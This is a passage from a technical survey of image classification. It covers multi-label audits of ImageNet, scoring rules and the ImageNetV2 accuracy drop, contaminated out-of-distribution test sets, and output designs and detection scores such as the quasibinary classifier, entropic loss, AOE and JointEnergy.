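Earlier audits of the same images found far fewer with several valid labels. In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) asked crowd workers to judge labels that six models had proposed. If every model agreed with the original label, the researchers kept it without asking the workers, who therefore saw only 24,889 images. A photograph of a large dog and a small cat would have skipped the check if all the models proposed only "dog". The workers were told to answer "yes" only if they were 95% sure that the object was there.

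In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020), three of the researchers judged every label that any of 72 models had ranked first, so they could not count objects outside those labels. The annotators for *From ImageNet to Image Classification* chose one label for each distinct object, which keeps synonyms from inflating the total. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (March 2026), Kisel, Volkov and colleagues asked for every object in the image that was on the label list. The study covers 625 categories and comes from the same group as the August one.

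| Audit | Images | Share with several valid labels | What could count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northcutt and colleagues (2021) | 5,440 suspected labelling errors | 11.0% | Labels found while checking suspected errors |
| Beyer and colleagues | 50,000, about half of them re-examined | 14.9% | Labels from six models, if raters were confident |
| Shankar and colleagues | 20,000 | 18.3% | Labels that at least one of 72 models ranked first |
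| *From ImageNet to Image Classification* | 10,000 | 21.6% | One label per distinct object |
| Volkov and colleagues | 50,000 | 33.3% | Objects noticed on first viewing |
| Kisel and colleagues | 31,250 | 37.9% | Every listed object |

The rates differ partly because they use different denominators. In Beyer and colleagues' labels, images with more than one label make up 14.9% of all 50,000 images, 15.9% of the 46,837 that ended up with any label, and about 29% of those the crowd workers saw.

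The rest depends largely on how hard people look. After months of training, Shankar and colleagues reviewed 2,000 images again and added labels to 531 of them. Volkov and colleagues began by asking annotators for every visible object, but stopped because the answers depended on each annotator's persistence. A photograph of a balloon, for example, also showed a minivan and a car wheel so small that people could recognise them only by zooming in and using context.

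The 33.3% probably reflects both sets of instructions, since Volkov and colleagues attribute the high rate to their original, exhaustive approach. The 37.9% is not directly comparable either, because the March study left out most of the wild animals that are hard to identify. No single rate is correct, but about a third is a reasonable estimate for objects that people notice fairly easily, and 15% is almost certainly too low.

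In 650 of the 2,156 multi-object images in *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, most annotators chose something other than the official label as the main object. For example, some images labeled "pickelhaube", a spiked helmet, show a military uniform more prominently.

### How classifiers answer when several labels are valid

Volkov and colleagues used the new labels to test ten models. EVA-02 is a classifier trained on ImageNet's own labels, SigLIP2 is a vision-language model, and GPT-5.4 is a multimodal language model that OpenAI released in 2026. GPT-5.4 answers in free text, which the researchers converted to the nearest listed label, so its score depends partly on that conversion. The table excludes images with no listed object.

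| Accuracy (%) | EVA-02 | SigLIP2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the original label | 91.3 | 85.8 | 72.5 |
| Matches any valid label | 91.4 | 88.4 | 77.6 |
| – images with one valid label | 91.5 | 89.1 | 77.9 |
| – images with several valid labels | 91.1 | 87.2 | 77.2 |
| – original label wrong, one valid label | 35.6 | 43.0 | 46.1 |
| – original label wrong, several valid labels | 29.8 | 36.6 | 40.2 |

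Accuracy is almost the same for images with one valid label and images with several. This is slightly surprising, since a classifier should be more likely to be right when six answers are acceptable. Volkov and colleagues suggest that images with many labels tend to be complex scenes full of small objects, and that this complexity cancels out the advantage.

All three models do badly on images whose original label was wrong, and their ranking reverses. These images are hard, but EVA-02 also seems to have learned the labelling mistakes. It matched the original label on about 43,940 images. It correctly answered 42,570 of the images whose original label was valid, so at most 42,570 of the matches can come from that group. The remaining matches, at least 1,370, must come from the 4,150 images with a wrong label, where EVA-02 gave the same wrong label or a synonym.

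Beyer and colleagues found a similar pattern in photographs labeled "desktop computer", most of which also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. A model that picked one of the valid labels at random would match the official one 29.9% of the time, but two of the best models of 2020 matched it 71.1% of the time. These models had learned which of several correct labels ImageNet tends to use, as the theory of softmax training predicts.

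Size also affects which object a classifier names. In multi-label images, EVA-02's answer matched the largest box in 58.8% of cases and the second largest in 32.7%. In images with at least five differently labeled boxes, it matched the fifth largest only 10.0% of the time.

To test whether the models could recognise the objects separately, Volkov and colleagues cropped every box and classified each of the 96,051 crops. EVA-02 recognised the largest object in 80.6% of images and at least one object in 92.2%. SigLIP2's figures were 81.5% and 92.2%. In roughly 10% of images, a model missed the largest object but recognised a smaller one. Some of this is luck, as in Karjauv's location-by-location test, because more crops give a model more chances to be right. Even so, cropping a scene to its largest object to restore the one-label rule would sometimes remove the only object the classifier can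 identify.

Cropping also removes helpful context. Over all the crops, EVA-02's accuracy was 58.0% and SigLIP2's was 69.2%. When Volkov and colleagues widened each crop as far as they could without including another box, both models reached about 78%. That test left out objects whose boxes overlapped, though, so some of the improvement may be because the remaining objects were easier to classify.

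### Scoring images with many valid labels or none

The usual ImageNet score, top-1 accuracy, accepts only the recorded label. Beyer and colleagues proposed accepting any valid label instead, and most later audits use some version of this rule. In *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, models scored about ten points lower on multi-object images than on the rest when only the recorded label counted. The gap almost disappeared when any valid label counted, so much of the apparent difficulty of these images came from accepting only one label.

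The new rule is also lenient because it scores only the first answer. If a photograph shows a dog and a cat, "dog" gets full marks, and a classifier that also found the cat would score no higher. Beyer and colleagues did check the models' second and third choices, which were much less accurate than the first but far better than chance.

Answer keys that list several labels per image still miss valid ones. In 2022, *When does dough become a bagel?* reviewed the remaining errors of top models on images that already had several accepted labels, and found that nearly half of these supposed errors were correct. Another 40% were obviously wrong to human reviewers, so better labels would not remove all the errors.

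Images with no listed object need a separate rule, and the two 2026 studies chose different ones. Let $I$ be all the images, $N$ those with no listed object, and $C$ the number of other images for which the classifier gives a valid label. The August study leaves $N$ out, and the March study counts every answer on $N$ as correct:

$$\text{August: } \frac{C}{|I| - |N|} \qquad\qquad \text{March: } \frac{C + |N|}{|I|}$$

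The March rule counts 1,345 of the 31,250 images as correct for every model, whatever it answers. Under the August rule, the score of a strong model, EVA-02, would fall only from 90.0% to 89.6%, while that of PaliGemma 2, the weakest model in the March study, would fall from 47.9% to 45.6%. Some of the improvement that Kisel and colleagues attribute to corrected labels therefore comes from images that every model gets right automatically.

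Neither rule measures what a classifier does when nothing on its list is present. Under the March rule, a classifier that calls an octopus a dog with 99% confidence gets the same mark as one that does so with 5% confidence, and under the August rule neither answer counts. Older scores have the same gap, because Beyer and colleagues discarded 3,163 images to which they could assign no label, and *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) discarded problematic images and accepted labels that reviewers had marked as unclear. These rules are reasonable for comparing how well models sort listed objects, but they leave out the images on which a classifier should abstain. Volkov and colleagues have published their annotations, so anyone can now measure how often a classifier confidently labels the 1,886 images with no listed object.

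### Do extra labels explain the drop on ImageNetV2?

ImageNetV2 is a set of 10,000 newer photographs that other researchers collected in 2019, following ImageNet's procedure as closely as they could. Models still scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on it than on the original validation images. Many people took this as evidence that even small changes in the data make classifiers much less accurate.

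Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues argue in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) that much of the accuracy drop on ImageNetV2 comes from the one-label rule. They count several valid labels in about 48% of ImageNetV2 images but only 16% of the original ImageNet images, so top-1 scoring would count more correct answers as errors on the newer set. The 315 models they tested lost roughly 6 to 14 points of top-1 accuracy on ImageNetV2. When any valid label counted as correct, the models lost 0 to 11 points, and 78 of them lost less than one point.

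The comparison of 48% with 16% is the weak point, because the two figures come from different audits. The 16% comes from Beyer and colleagues, who skipped about half the images and required confident raters. The 48% comes from *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (Anzaku, Hong and colleagues, 2024), whose annotators looked at every image and chose from 20 suggested labels. A more thorough search finds more labels in any set of photographs. Because the any-label score accepts any of them, the method itself would raise the ImageNetV2 scores and shrink the gap.

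Shankar and colleagues avoided this problem by having the same people label both sets. Their rates, as cited by Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues, were 30.0% for the original set and 34.4% for ImageNetV2, in samples of 1,000 images from each. The difference is 4.4 points instead of 32.

A rough calculation shows how much such differences could explain. If top-1 accuracy is ten points lower on multi-label images, as in *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, raising their share by 32 percentage points would lower overall accuracy by $0.32 \times 10 = 3.2$ points, and raising it by 4.4 would lower accuracy by about 0.4. Even with the 32-point increase, an 11-point drop would require accuracy to be about 34 points lower on multi-label images. The gap on ImageNetV2 may be more than ten points, since half of its multi-label images have three or more labels, but it is unlikely to be as large as 34.

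Shankar and colleagues also compared people with models, accepting any valid label on both ImageNet and ImageNetV2. Every model still scored 5 to 8 points lower on ImageNetV2, while the five human labellers' scores differed by less than one point between the two sets.

| Accuracy with any valid label (%) | Original images | ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, a standard network | 84.2 | 75.7 |
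| FixRes, the best model tested | 95.5 | 89.6 |
| Most accurate human labeller | 97.3 | 96.5 |

The loss of 5 to 8 points is smaller than the usual 11 to 14, so scoring may explain part of the drop. The two ranges are not strictly comparable, because ImageNetV2 has three versions and it is unclear which one Shankar and colleagues sampled. But the newer photographs were harder for the models in some way that they were not for people, and extra labels alone cannot explain that.

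Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues partly concede the point. They found that even among images with the same number of labels, models were usually somewhat worse at identifying the full set on ImageNetV2. On their stricter score, which tests whether a model's top $k$ answers match all $k$ valid labels, the gap narrows to between 0 and 6 points. That result is difficult to interpret because the formula they print does not fit the scores they report. The formula counts agreement over all 1,000 labels, so a model that missed all nine objects in an image would still get 98.2%, but their best reported score, on artificial scenes of two to nine objects, is 74.5%.

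Engstrom and colleagues, cited by Anzaku, Hong and colleagues, instead traced much of the drop in ImageNetV2 scores to a statistical bias in how the dataset's makers selected images. Correcting for this bias reduced the unexplained drop from 11.7 points to 3.6. Extra labels probably lowered the scores too, but the evidence supports a contribution of a few points at most.

### Listed objects in test sets that should have none

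*In or Out?* (2023) found that many images used to test out-of-distribution (OOD) detection contain a listed object, though they are supposed to contain none. The paper checked the collections that researchers commonly used to test ImageNet classifiers. A listed object appeared in 59.5% of the images in Places, a set of scene photographs, and 57.0% of those in Species, but only 4.9% of those in OpenImage-O.

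These images distort the scores because correctly accepting them counts as an error. A perfect detector set to accept 95% of images with a listed object would reject every image without one. On Places, it would accept 95% of the 59.5% of images that contain a listed object, so its FPR95 would be 57% instead of zero. Its AUROC would be about 0.70 instead of 1, since it could not rank ordinary ID images above the ID images in the OOD set.

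A worse detector can even come out ahead. Suppose that a second detector often overlooks listed objects in the background and accepts only half of the mislabelled images, but also wrongly accepts 10% of the true OOD images. Its FPR95 would be

$$0.595 \times 0.5 + 0.405 \times 0.1 = 0.338$$

or 34%, which looks far better than the perfect detector's 57%. A researcher who chose between them on this test would choose the one that misses more listed objects. Older comparisons that rely on Places or Species are therefore weak evidence about which method is best.

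*In or Out?* introduced a replacement called NINCO, with 5,879 images from 64 unlisted categories. Its makers inspected each image to confirm that it contained no listed object. ImageNet-OOD, the larger hand-checked collection, covers 637 categories. Liang and colleagues used both of these clean test sets in 2025. Researchers can learn little from them about how classifiers handle mixed images, because both sets exclude such images by design.

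The ID images in these tests are not perfectly clean either. If 3.8% of ImageNet's validation images contain no listed object, a perfect detector should reject them, and its AUROC could reach only about 0.98 even against a clean OOD set. FPR95 is barely affected, because it is measured at a threshold that already rejects 5% of ID images.

Volkov and colleagues have since looked for errors in six other test sets that use ImageNet's categories. Among images on which GPT-5.4 and a larger version of SigLIP2 agreed, they counted how often both contradicted the official label. This happened 1.7 to 5.8 times as often as on the re-annotated ImageNet images. For ImageNetV2, they estimate at least 436 wrong labels among 10,000 images. The estimate assumes that the two models are equally reliable on every set. This assumption is doubtful for the deliberately hard photographs of ImageNet-A, where some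 apparent labelling errors may be mistakes both models made.

Audits can measure how common these images are in a benchmark, but the rates do not apply to actual use. People found ImageNet's photographs by searching for listed categories, which is why 96% of them contain a listed object. A camera on a car or in a forest records whatever is in front of it, so the share of its images with no listed object could be much higher. Audits also cannot measure the harm from a wrong label, because nobody acts on benchmark labels and the harm depends on what a person or machine does with the label.

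## Training experiments: changing the output design

When a classifier calls an octopus a dog, the cause may be its output design, its training images or the network that computes its features. Several groups have tried to isolate the effect of the output design by keeping the images and network the same and changing only the output or the loss, the measure of error that training reduces.

### One normaliser for all labels and images

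In 2020, Liao and colleagues built their quasibinary classifier by changing only the last step of the computation. Softmax divides the exponential of each logit by the sum for that image, and a sigmoid divides it by one plus itself. The quasibinary classifier divides it by a single number $C$, which is the same for every label and every image:

$$q_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{C}, \qquad C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\sum_{k} e^{z_k^{(i)}}$$

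The sums run over all labels $k$ and all images $i$ in a training batch, and $N$ is the total number of correct labels in that batch.

The formula for $C$ follows from a constraint on the sum of the label probabilities. This sum is the expected number of labels, so it should be two for a photograph of a dog and a cat, and zero for an octopus. To keep the computation manageable, Liao and colleagues enforce the correct total only for the batch as a whole.

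Suppose a batch holds two photographs from the theory example: the dog and cat, with logits 4, 4 and −2, and the faint resemblances, with logits −2, −2 and −8. The batch has two correct labels, so $C$ is 54.8. The first photograph gets 0.996 for dog, 0.996 for cat and 0.002 for car, while every label on the second gets less than 0.003. Softmax gives both photographs the same probabilities. The batch total alone does not prevent the second photograph from getting some of the probability, but the loss discourages this, because probability on an absent label raises $C$ and so lowers the probability of the labels that are present.

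After training, Liao and colleagues fix $C$ at a running average of its earlier values. Because $q_k$ can exceed 1, they penalize this during training and clip the roughly 0.1% of test outputs that still do.

To test the design on unlisted objects, they used CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 20 groups of five related categories. They removed the labels of two categories in each group, leaving 60 listed and 40 unlisted categories, and called the result CIFAR60+40. Both softmax classifiers in the comparison were also trained with a special loss for unlisted images. One loss pushed the probabilities toward being equal across all labels, and the other lowered the highest probability.

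| Classifier | Accuracy on listed images (%) | Mean top confidence on unlisted images (%) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoids | 77.8 | 14.7 | 0.901 |
| Softmax, equal probabilities | 80.7 | 59.8 | 0.800 |
| Softmax, top probability pushed down | 45.2 | 7.4 | 0.764 |
| Quasibinary | 80.6 | 6.9 | 0.913 |

The quasibinary classifier does well on every measure, but it beats sigmoids by only 0.012 in AUROC. Mean confidence on unlisted images is a poor measure of how well a classifier can reject them, since it can be low simply because the classifier's confidence is low on all images. This is roughly what happened with the second softmax classifier. Its mean confidence on unlisted images was only 7.4%, but it was the worst at ranking listed images above unlisted ones.

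The test was also easy. All 40 unlisted categories appeared in training as images with no label, so the classifiers never had to reject a new kind of object. The photographs are only 32 pixels wide, and each mainly shows one object.

Liao and colleagues tested scenes with several listed objects on MS-COCO, a set of everyday photographs with 80 categories and about three labels per image. Calibration error, the average gap between a classifier's confidence and how often it is right, was 26.8% for sigmoids, 32.2% for softmax and 2.8% for the quasibinary classifier. Softmax and quasibinary both scored 54.7 on F1, which measures the quality of the chosen labels, while sigmoids scored 51.2. The quasibinary classifier therefore gave better probabilities than softmax but did not choose better labels. Every classifier had to return exactly four labels, so the test doesn't show whether any could return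 only two when only two were correct.

The 26.8% for sigmoids may not come from ordinary sigmoids. Liao and colleagues print the four highest scores for each of ten photographs with several labels, and the sigmoid scores never add up to more than 100%. For a skier, they are 92.5% for person, 7.4% for skis, 0.1% for backpack and 0.0% for snowboard. Scores from independent sigmoids should often add up to more than 100% when several objects are plainly visible. These scores appear to have been rescaled to sum to one, which would make their calibration much worse.

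### Do sigmoids fail with long label lists?

Liao and colleagues also reported that sigmoid classifiers failed to converge (training never settled on a useful solution) on datasets with 200 and 1,000 categories. One of their networks failed with 100 categories. If this were a general limit, multi-label classifiers would be impractical for a list as long as ImageNet's.

Later results contradict it. Beyer and colleagues, also in 2020, trained three sizes of network on all 1,000 ImageNet categories for three lengths of time. Sigmoids beat softmax in all nine comparisons, by 0.3 to 1.0 points on the original labels and by 0.4 to 1.1 points when any valid label counted as correct. In *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* (2020), a network trained with sigmoids clearly converged, reaching 93.2% accuracy on its ImageNet training images, against 93.6% with softmax.

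The training settings are a more likely cause of the failure. In *ResNet strikes back*, Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021) found it difficult to make sigmoid training converge with stochastic gradient descent, the usual method for adjusting a network's weights, which Liao and colleagues also used. With a different method, Wightman and colleagues' sigmoid network reached 80.4% on ImageNet. The difficulty may arise at the start of training, when each of the 1,000 sigmoids gives about 0.5 but 999 of them should give 0. The total loss is then $1000 \times \log 2 \approx 693$, compared with $\log 1000 \approx 6.9$ for softmax, so settings that suit softmax can make the first steps far too large.

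Some designs remain hard to train. *Revisiting One-vs-All Classifiers for Predictive Uncertainty and Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (2020) reports trouble on ImageNet with a version that computes its logits from distances. On smaller datasets, it found that softmax made more overconfident errors on out-of-distribution images than sigmoids did. *Collective Decision of One-vs-Rest Networks for Open Set Recognition* (2021) attributes this difference partly to training, because each sigmoid also learns directly from images that don't match its label.

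Li, Xiao and Shen (2025) add a related reason in *BCE vs. CE in Deep Feature Learning*. Softmax training only requires the right logit to be higher than the wrong ones in the same image, while sigmoid training pushes the right logits in all images above one shared threshold and the wrong ones below it. Ordinary sigmoids therefore already encourage something close to what Liao and colleagues wanted from a shared $C$.

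The ImageNet studies measured only the top-ranked label, though. They found that sigmoids do not reduce accuracy with a long label list, but they did not measure how often a sigmoid classifier returns both labels for a dog and a cat, or none for an octopus. The quasibinary classifier did converge on ImageNet, with an error of 25.4% against 23.9% for softmax, so it has no clear advantage over well-trained sigmoids on that collection.

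### A class for everything else

Developers train a softmax classifier with a background class by collecting outlier images (OOD images used in training) and giving them all one extra label. If the listed labels are dog, cat and car, images of a lamp and a tomato would both go into the fourth class.

The simplest version needs no outlier images. *Reducing Network Agnostophobia* (Dhamija, Günther and Boult, 2018) recounts that Matan and colleagues added a constant to the softmax for handwriting recognition in 1990. The constant acts like an extra "none" output whose logit never changes. The other logits are compared with this fixed value, so their overall level affects the probabilities again. If the fixed logit is 0, dog and cat each get 0.495 in the photograph of both animals, and "none" gets 0.009. For the faint resemblances, dog and cat each get 0.106 and "none" gets 0.787.

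*Drainage* (2025) also uses an extra output with a constant logit in its open set test. The test left four of ten categories out of training and used them as unlisted objects, and was repeated with five different choices of the four. On CIFAR-10, the average AUROC rose from 0.673 with a plain softmax to 0.724 with the extra output as the score. On photographs of house numbers, it rose only from 0.910 to 0.923. The extra output did better in all ten comparisons, but 0.724 is still weak.

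A background class trained on outlier images must cover all unlisted objects, even though the training images include only a small sample of them. Dhamija and colleagues point out that it also requires the network to map all unlisted objects to one region of feature space, even if they have nothing in common. They demonstrated the problem with a small network trained to classify handwritten digits, with letters as background. When they gave it Devanagari characters, most fell in the background region, but many fell among the digits and got high probabilities.

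Adding several background outputs doesn't solve this by itself. In *Neural Collapse on Imbalanced Datasets and Open-Set Scenario*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) studied outputs for categories with no training images. They proved that the weights of all these outputs become identical when the loss reaches its minimum, so separate outputs for lamps, tomatoes and octopuses would act as one. With sigmoids, the loss also keeps pushing their logits down without limit, so they would eventually respond to no image. The proof assumes the features can take any value, and real training stops short of the minimum, but the result suggests that a spare output needs examples to become useful.

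### Equal probabilities instead of an extra output

Dhamija and colleagues proposed two losses that use outlier images without a background class. For an image with a listed object, the entropic open-set loss is the usual softmax loss. For an outlier it is

$$-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p_k$$

which is lowest when all $K$ labels have the same probability. With three labels, a lamp should get 1/3 for dog, cat and car, and a threshold on the MSP can then reject it.

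The objectosphere loss adds a condition on the features. Let $\lVert\phi(x)\rVert$ be the length of the feature vector, roughly how strongly the network responds to the image. The extra term is

$$\lambda \max(\xi - \lVert\phi(x)\rVert,\, 0)^2 \ \text{ for listed objects,} \qquad \lambda \lVert\phi(x)\rVert^2 \ \text{ for outliers}$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the term and $\xi$ the minimum length for listed objects. If the last layer has no fixed offsets, a feature vector of zero makes every logit zero, which gives equal probabilities. Dhamija and colleagues also tried a scaled score, which multiplies the softmax probability by the feature length.

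Feature length could matter for scenes with several objects. If a classifier's only labels are dog, cat and car, equal probabilities are also the ideal softmax output for a photograph that shows all three, provided annotators picked one label at random. The MSP score would then be the same for a scene with every listed object as for a scene with none. The scene with listed objects could still be distinguished if it produced a longer feature vector, although Dhamija and colleagues did not test this. With 1,000 labels the overlap is small, since two equally likely labels get 0.5 each and an ideal outlier gets 0.001 per label.

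They compared the designs by setting the threshold to accept 1% of OOD images and counting the images from listed categories that the classifier both accepted and labelled correctly. The first column is for the small digit network. The other two are for a larger network trained on the ten CIFAR-10 categories, with half of CIFAR-100's groups as outliers.

| Listed images accepted and correct (%) | Devanagari characters | House numbers | Unseen CIFAR-100 groups |
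|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | 7.8 | 46.0 | 23.4 |
| Background class | 75.3 | 48.0 | 34.3 |
| Entropic open-set loss | 95.8 | 42.8 | 35.0 |
| Objectosphere loss | 96.6 | 50.7 | 36.0 |
| Objectosphere loss, scaled score | not reported | 54.5 | 43.3 |

The new losses clearly outperformed the alternatives on handwriting, but their advantage was much less clear on photographs. The entropic loss did worse than a plain softmax on house numbers and performed nearly the same as the background class on unseen CIFAR-100 groups. Only the scaled score had a large advantage on those groups.

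The choice of outliers also mattered. A digit network trained to reject letters could reject CIFAR photographs too, but one trained to reject photographs did not reliably reject letters. Outliers are therefore more useful for training when they resemble the listed categories than when they are random photographs.

### Unlisted categories seen and not seen in training

Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison on ImageNet photographs in *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques*, using the same type of network throughout. They made three tests from different sets of categories. In each, some unlisted categories supplied outliers for training and others appeared only during testing. The table again shows how many listed images the classifier accepted and labelled correctly, this time with a threshold that accepts 10% of OOD images. All figures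 use the MSP as the score.

| Listed categories | Unlisted test images | Plain softmax (%) | Background class (%) | Entropic loss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | Seen: other four-legged animals | 44.1 | 61.9 | 68.4 |
| Dogs | Unseen: devices, vehicles, food | 55.0 | 54.7 | 66.7 |
| Some hunting dogs | Seen: other hunting dogs | 33.9 | 46.8 | 60.6 |
| Some hunting dogs | Unseen: other four-legged animals | 44.0 | 39.7 | 47.6 |
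| Varied objects | Seen: related categories | 43.3 | 55.8 | 65.6 |
| Varied objects | Unseen: related categories | 54.0 | 54.9 | 56.8 |

The test photographs were all new, so "seen" refers only to the category. The entropic loss gained 22 to 27 points over a plain softmax on seen categories, but only 3 to 12 on unseen ones. The background class gained 12 to 18 points on seen categories and almost nothing on unseen ones, where it lost four points in one test. Outlier training therefore works best for unlisted objects that a builder can name in advance. A wildlife project that knows its cameras will photograph cows should train on cows, but this may not help much with objects it didn't anticipate, such as an umbrella.

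Bisgin and colleagues conclude that the background class was almost never the best choice. However, some of the entropic loss's lead may come from how outliers were weighted rather than from the output design. For the background class, they gave outliers less weight so that the many outliers wouldn't dominate training, while the entropic loss counted each outlier as much as a listed image. With the entropic loss, accuracy on listed images without any rejection also fell from 77.7% to 76.3% in the test with varied objects.

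These results also cast some doubt on the comparison by Liao and colleagues. Their first softmax classifier had nearly the same target for outliers as the entropic loss, but its AUROC on seen categories was only 0.800, while the networks that Bisgin and colleagues trained with the entropic loss reached 0.91 to 0.99. The two studies used different images and networks, so this is not proof, but a better-tuned softmax might have come closer to the quasibinary classifier.

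### Softer targets for outliers

Equal probabilities may be the wrong target for an outlier that resembles a listed object. In *AOE*, Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a school bus shown to a classifier whose labels are cat, dog and truck. The bus is unlisted, but it's much more like a truck than a cat, and the equal target penalises the network for representing this resemblance. They argue that the equal target reduces the gap in confidence between listed and unlisted objects.

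Their method, AOE, divides the network's own logits for the outlier by a number $T$, called the temperature, and uses the softmax of the result as the target. Suppose the bus has logits of 0 for cat, 0 for dog and 4 for truck. The plain softmax gives truck 0.96. With $T = 4$, the target becomes 0.21, 0.21 and 0.58, which is much less confident but still favours truck. A very high $T$ brings back equal probabilities. The method learns $T$ during training, within the range 1 to 10, and discards it afterwards.

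Wan and colleagues compared AOE with both older designs on the same network. ImageNet-200 contains 200 ImageNet categories, and the outliers came from the other 800. "Near" test images resemble the listed categories more than "far" ones do. The table gives FPR95, so lower is better.

| FPR95 (%) | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-100, near | ImageNet-200, near | ImageNet-200, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | 48.2 | 54.8 | 54.8 | 35.4 |
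| T2FNorm, no outliers in training | 26.5 | 58.5 | 55.7 | 25.3 |
| Outliers, equal probabilities | 19.8 | 30.7 | 52.6 | 35.2 |
| Outliers, extra class | 22.6 | 30.5 | 51.6 | 34.3 |
| Outliers, AOE | 17.4 | 30.1 | 50.8 | 33.1 |

The three outlier methods are within about five points of one another on each test, so the form of the target matters less than whether outliers help. They help a lot on the CIFAR tests, where the outliers and some of the near test images come from different categories of the same collection, Tiny ImageNet. On ImageNet-200 they help by four points at most, and T2FNorm, which changes training without using outliers, does much better on the far images. Even with AOE, the classifier accepts half of the near images it should reject.

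A further test suggests why the targets perform so similarly. When Wan and colleagues gave each outlier a random listed label, FPR95 on the near CIFAR-100 images was 31.0%, less than one point worse than with AOE. This makes sense because a softmax trained on random labels learns to spread its probability evenly. AOE had a clearer advantage on far images, where FPR95 was 46.1%, against 51.2% with random labels. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that AOE helps less when the outliers are unlike anything on the list, because its targets then become nearly equal.

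### What label should a mixed image get?

A dog beside a lamp is an in-distribution image, so its training label should be "dog". If the outliers used to train a background class show only isolated unlisted objects, the class may easily learn to detect lamps rather than the absence of dogs, cats and cars.

Suppose the dog's part of the image has local logits of 8 for dog and −4 for everything else, and the lamp's part has 8 for background and −4 for everything else. Under the averaging formula, dog and background tie at 0.499 if each part fills half the image. If the lamp's part fills 60%, background gets 0.92 and the classifier's output is "no listed object." Training on many mixed images labeled "dog" could correct this. Sigmoids avoid the conflict because the targets are 1 for dog and 0 for cat and car, whatever unlisted objects are in the picture. Object detectors mostly avoid it too,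 because they apply their background class to one region at a time.

Outlier collections can also contain mixed images by accident. About a third of ImageNet photographs have several valid labels, so some of the outliers that Wan and colleagues took from the other 800 categories almost certainly show one of the 200 listed objects. Training with a background class teaches the network to ignore that object, and training with the equal target teaches it to give every label the same probability. AOE might be less harmful because its target keeps some of the network's original preference, but Wan and colleagues did not examine this.

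Researchers have trained classifiers on combinations of two listed objects in opposite ways. Wightman and colleagues blended pairs of training photographs, or pasted part of one onto another, and set the targets for both labels to 1, which worked better than dividing a total of 1 between them. *Learning Placeholders for Open-Set Recognition* blends the features of two listed categories partway through the network and trains the classifier to label the result "unknown". A real photograph of a dog and a cat could resemble either kind of blend. The first method would encourage the classifier to name both animals, and the second could encourage it to reject the picture.

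None of these experiments tested photographs chosen because they contain several unlisted objects. The CIFAR images are too small and simple. The MS-COCO photographs often show unlisted things, but the scores count only the 80 listed categories. The ImageNet comparisons use one label per photograph, with no record of what else is in it. So the experiments can't show whether a lamp, a tomato and an octopus together are easier or harder to reject than an octopus alone. Pasting one, two or three unlisted objects into the same scene and running the existing networks on the results would be an easy way to find out.

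## Detection benchmarks: telling that no listed object is present

With the usual probability threshold of 0.5, a multi-label classifier assigns no label to an image whose highest logit is negative. But zero may be a poor cutoff, and another score may work better than the highest logit. Researchers use detection benchmarks to compare ways of turning a trained classifier's logits into one score per image. They measure how well each score separates images with a listed object from images without one.

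### Three scores from the same logits

Researchers can still compute MSP, by applying a softmax to logits that the network learned with sigmoids, and MaxLogit, the highest logit. JointEnergy, which Wang, Liu and colleagues introduced in *Can multi-label classification networks know what they don’t know?* (2021), adds up a term for every label:

$$\text{JointEnergy} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \log(1 + e^{z_k})$$

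A label with a logit of 4 adds 4.02 to the sum, one at 0 adds 0.69, and one at −6 adds only 0.002. For all three scores, a higher value means that the image is more likely to be ID. With the labels dog, cat and car and invented logits, they compare as follows:

| Photograph | Logits | MSP | MaxLogit | JointEnergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dog | 4, −1, −3 | 0.992 | 4 | 4.38 |
| A dog and a cat | 4, 4, −2 | 0.499 | 4 | 8.16 |
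| Two unlisted objects that faintly resemble a dog and a cat | −2, −2, −8 | 0.499 | −2 | 0.25 |

Adding a cat to the dog photograph halves the MSP, leaves MaxLogit unchanged and nearly doubles JointEnergy.

MSP also has a problem with long label lists, even when there is only one object. Basart (2021), in *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks*, notes that a classifier with many similar labels spreads its probability among them, so a detector that relies on the top probability wrongly rejects clear photographs. He found that MaxLogit, which became the usual baseline, beat earlier methods on large multiclass collections, on multi-label scenes and on driving scenes in which the detector had to mark the unknown object.

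### The case for adding up the labels

Wang and colleagues argue that several active labels are a sign of an ID image, since an OOD image should activate none. MaxLogit loses this information because it keeps only the largest logit. Wang and colleagues instead treat each sigmoid as a softmax with two options, "absent" with a logit of 0 and "present" with a logit of $z_k$. The negative energy of that pair is $\log(e^0 + e^{z_k})$, and JointEnergy sums this over the labels.

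They also derive a probabilistic meaning for the sum. It contains the likelihood of the image given that every label on the list applies, which is hard to interpret when the list has 80 labels and no photograph shows all 80 objects. There is a simpler reading. Because $1 - \sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^z)$,

$$\sum_{k} \log(1+e^{z_k}) = -\log \prod_{k} \bigl(1-\sigma(z_k)\bigr)$$

If the sigmoids are accurate and the objects appear independently, the product is the probability that the image contains no listed object. The JointEnergy of 0.25 in the table's last row corresponds to the 78% calculated for that photograph. Under these two assumptions, no other score could rank the images better. Mei, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Label Out-of-Distribution Detection with Spectral Normalized Joint Energy*, cite a 2023 analysis by Zhang and Taneva-Popova that also found JointEnergy to be the optimal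 probabilistic score. But the assumptions can fail. For example, if nearly every training image contains a listed object, training does little to make the sigmoids accurate on an octopus.

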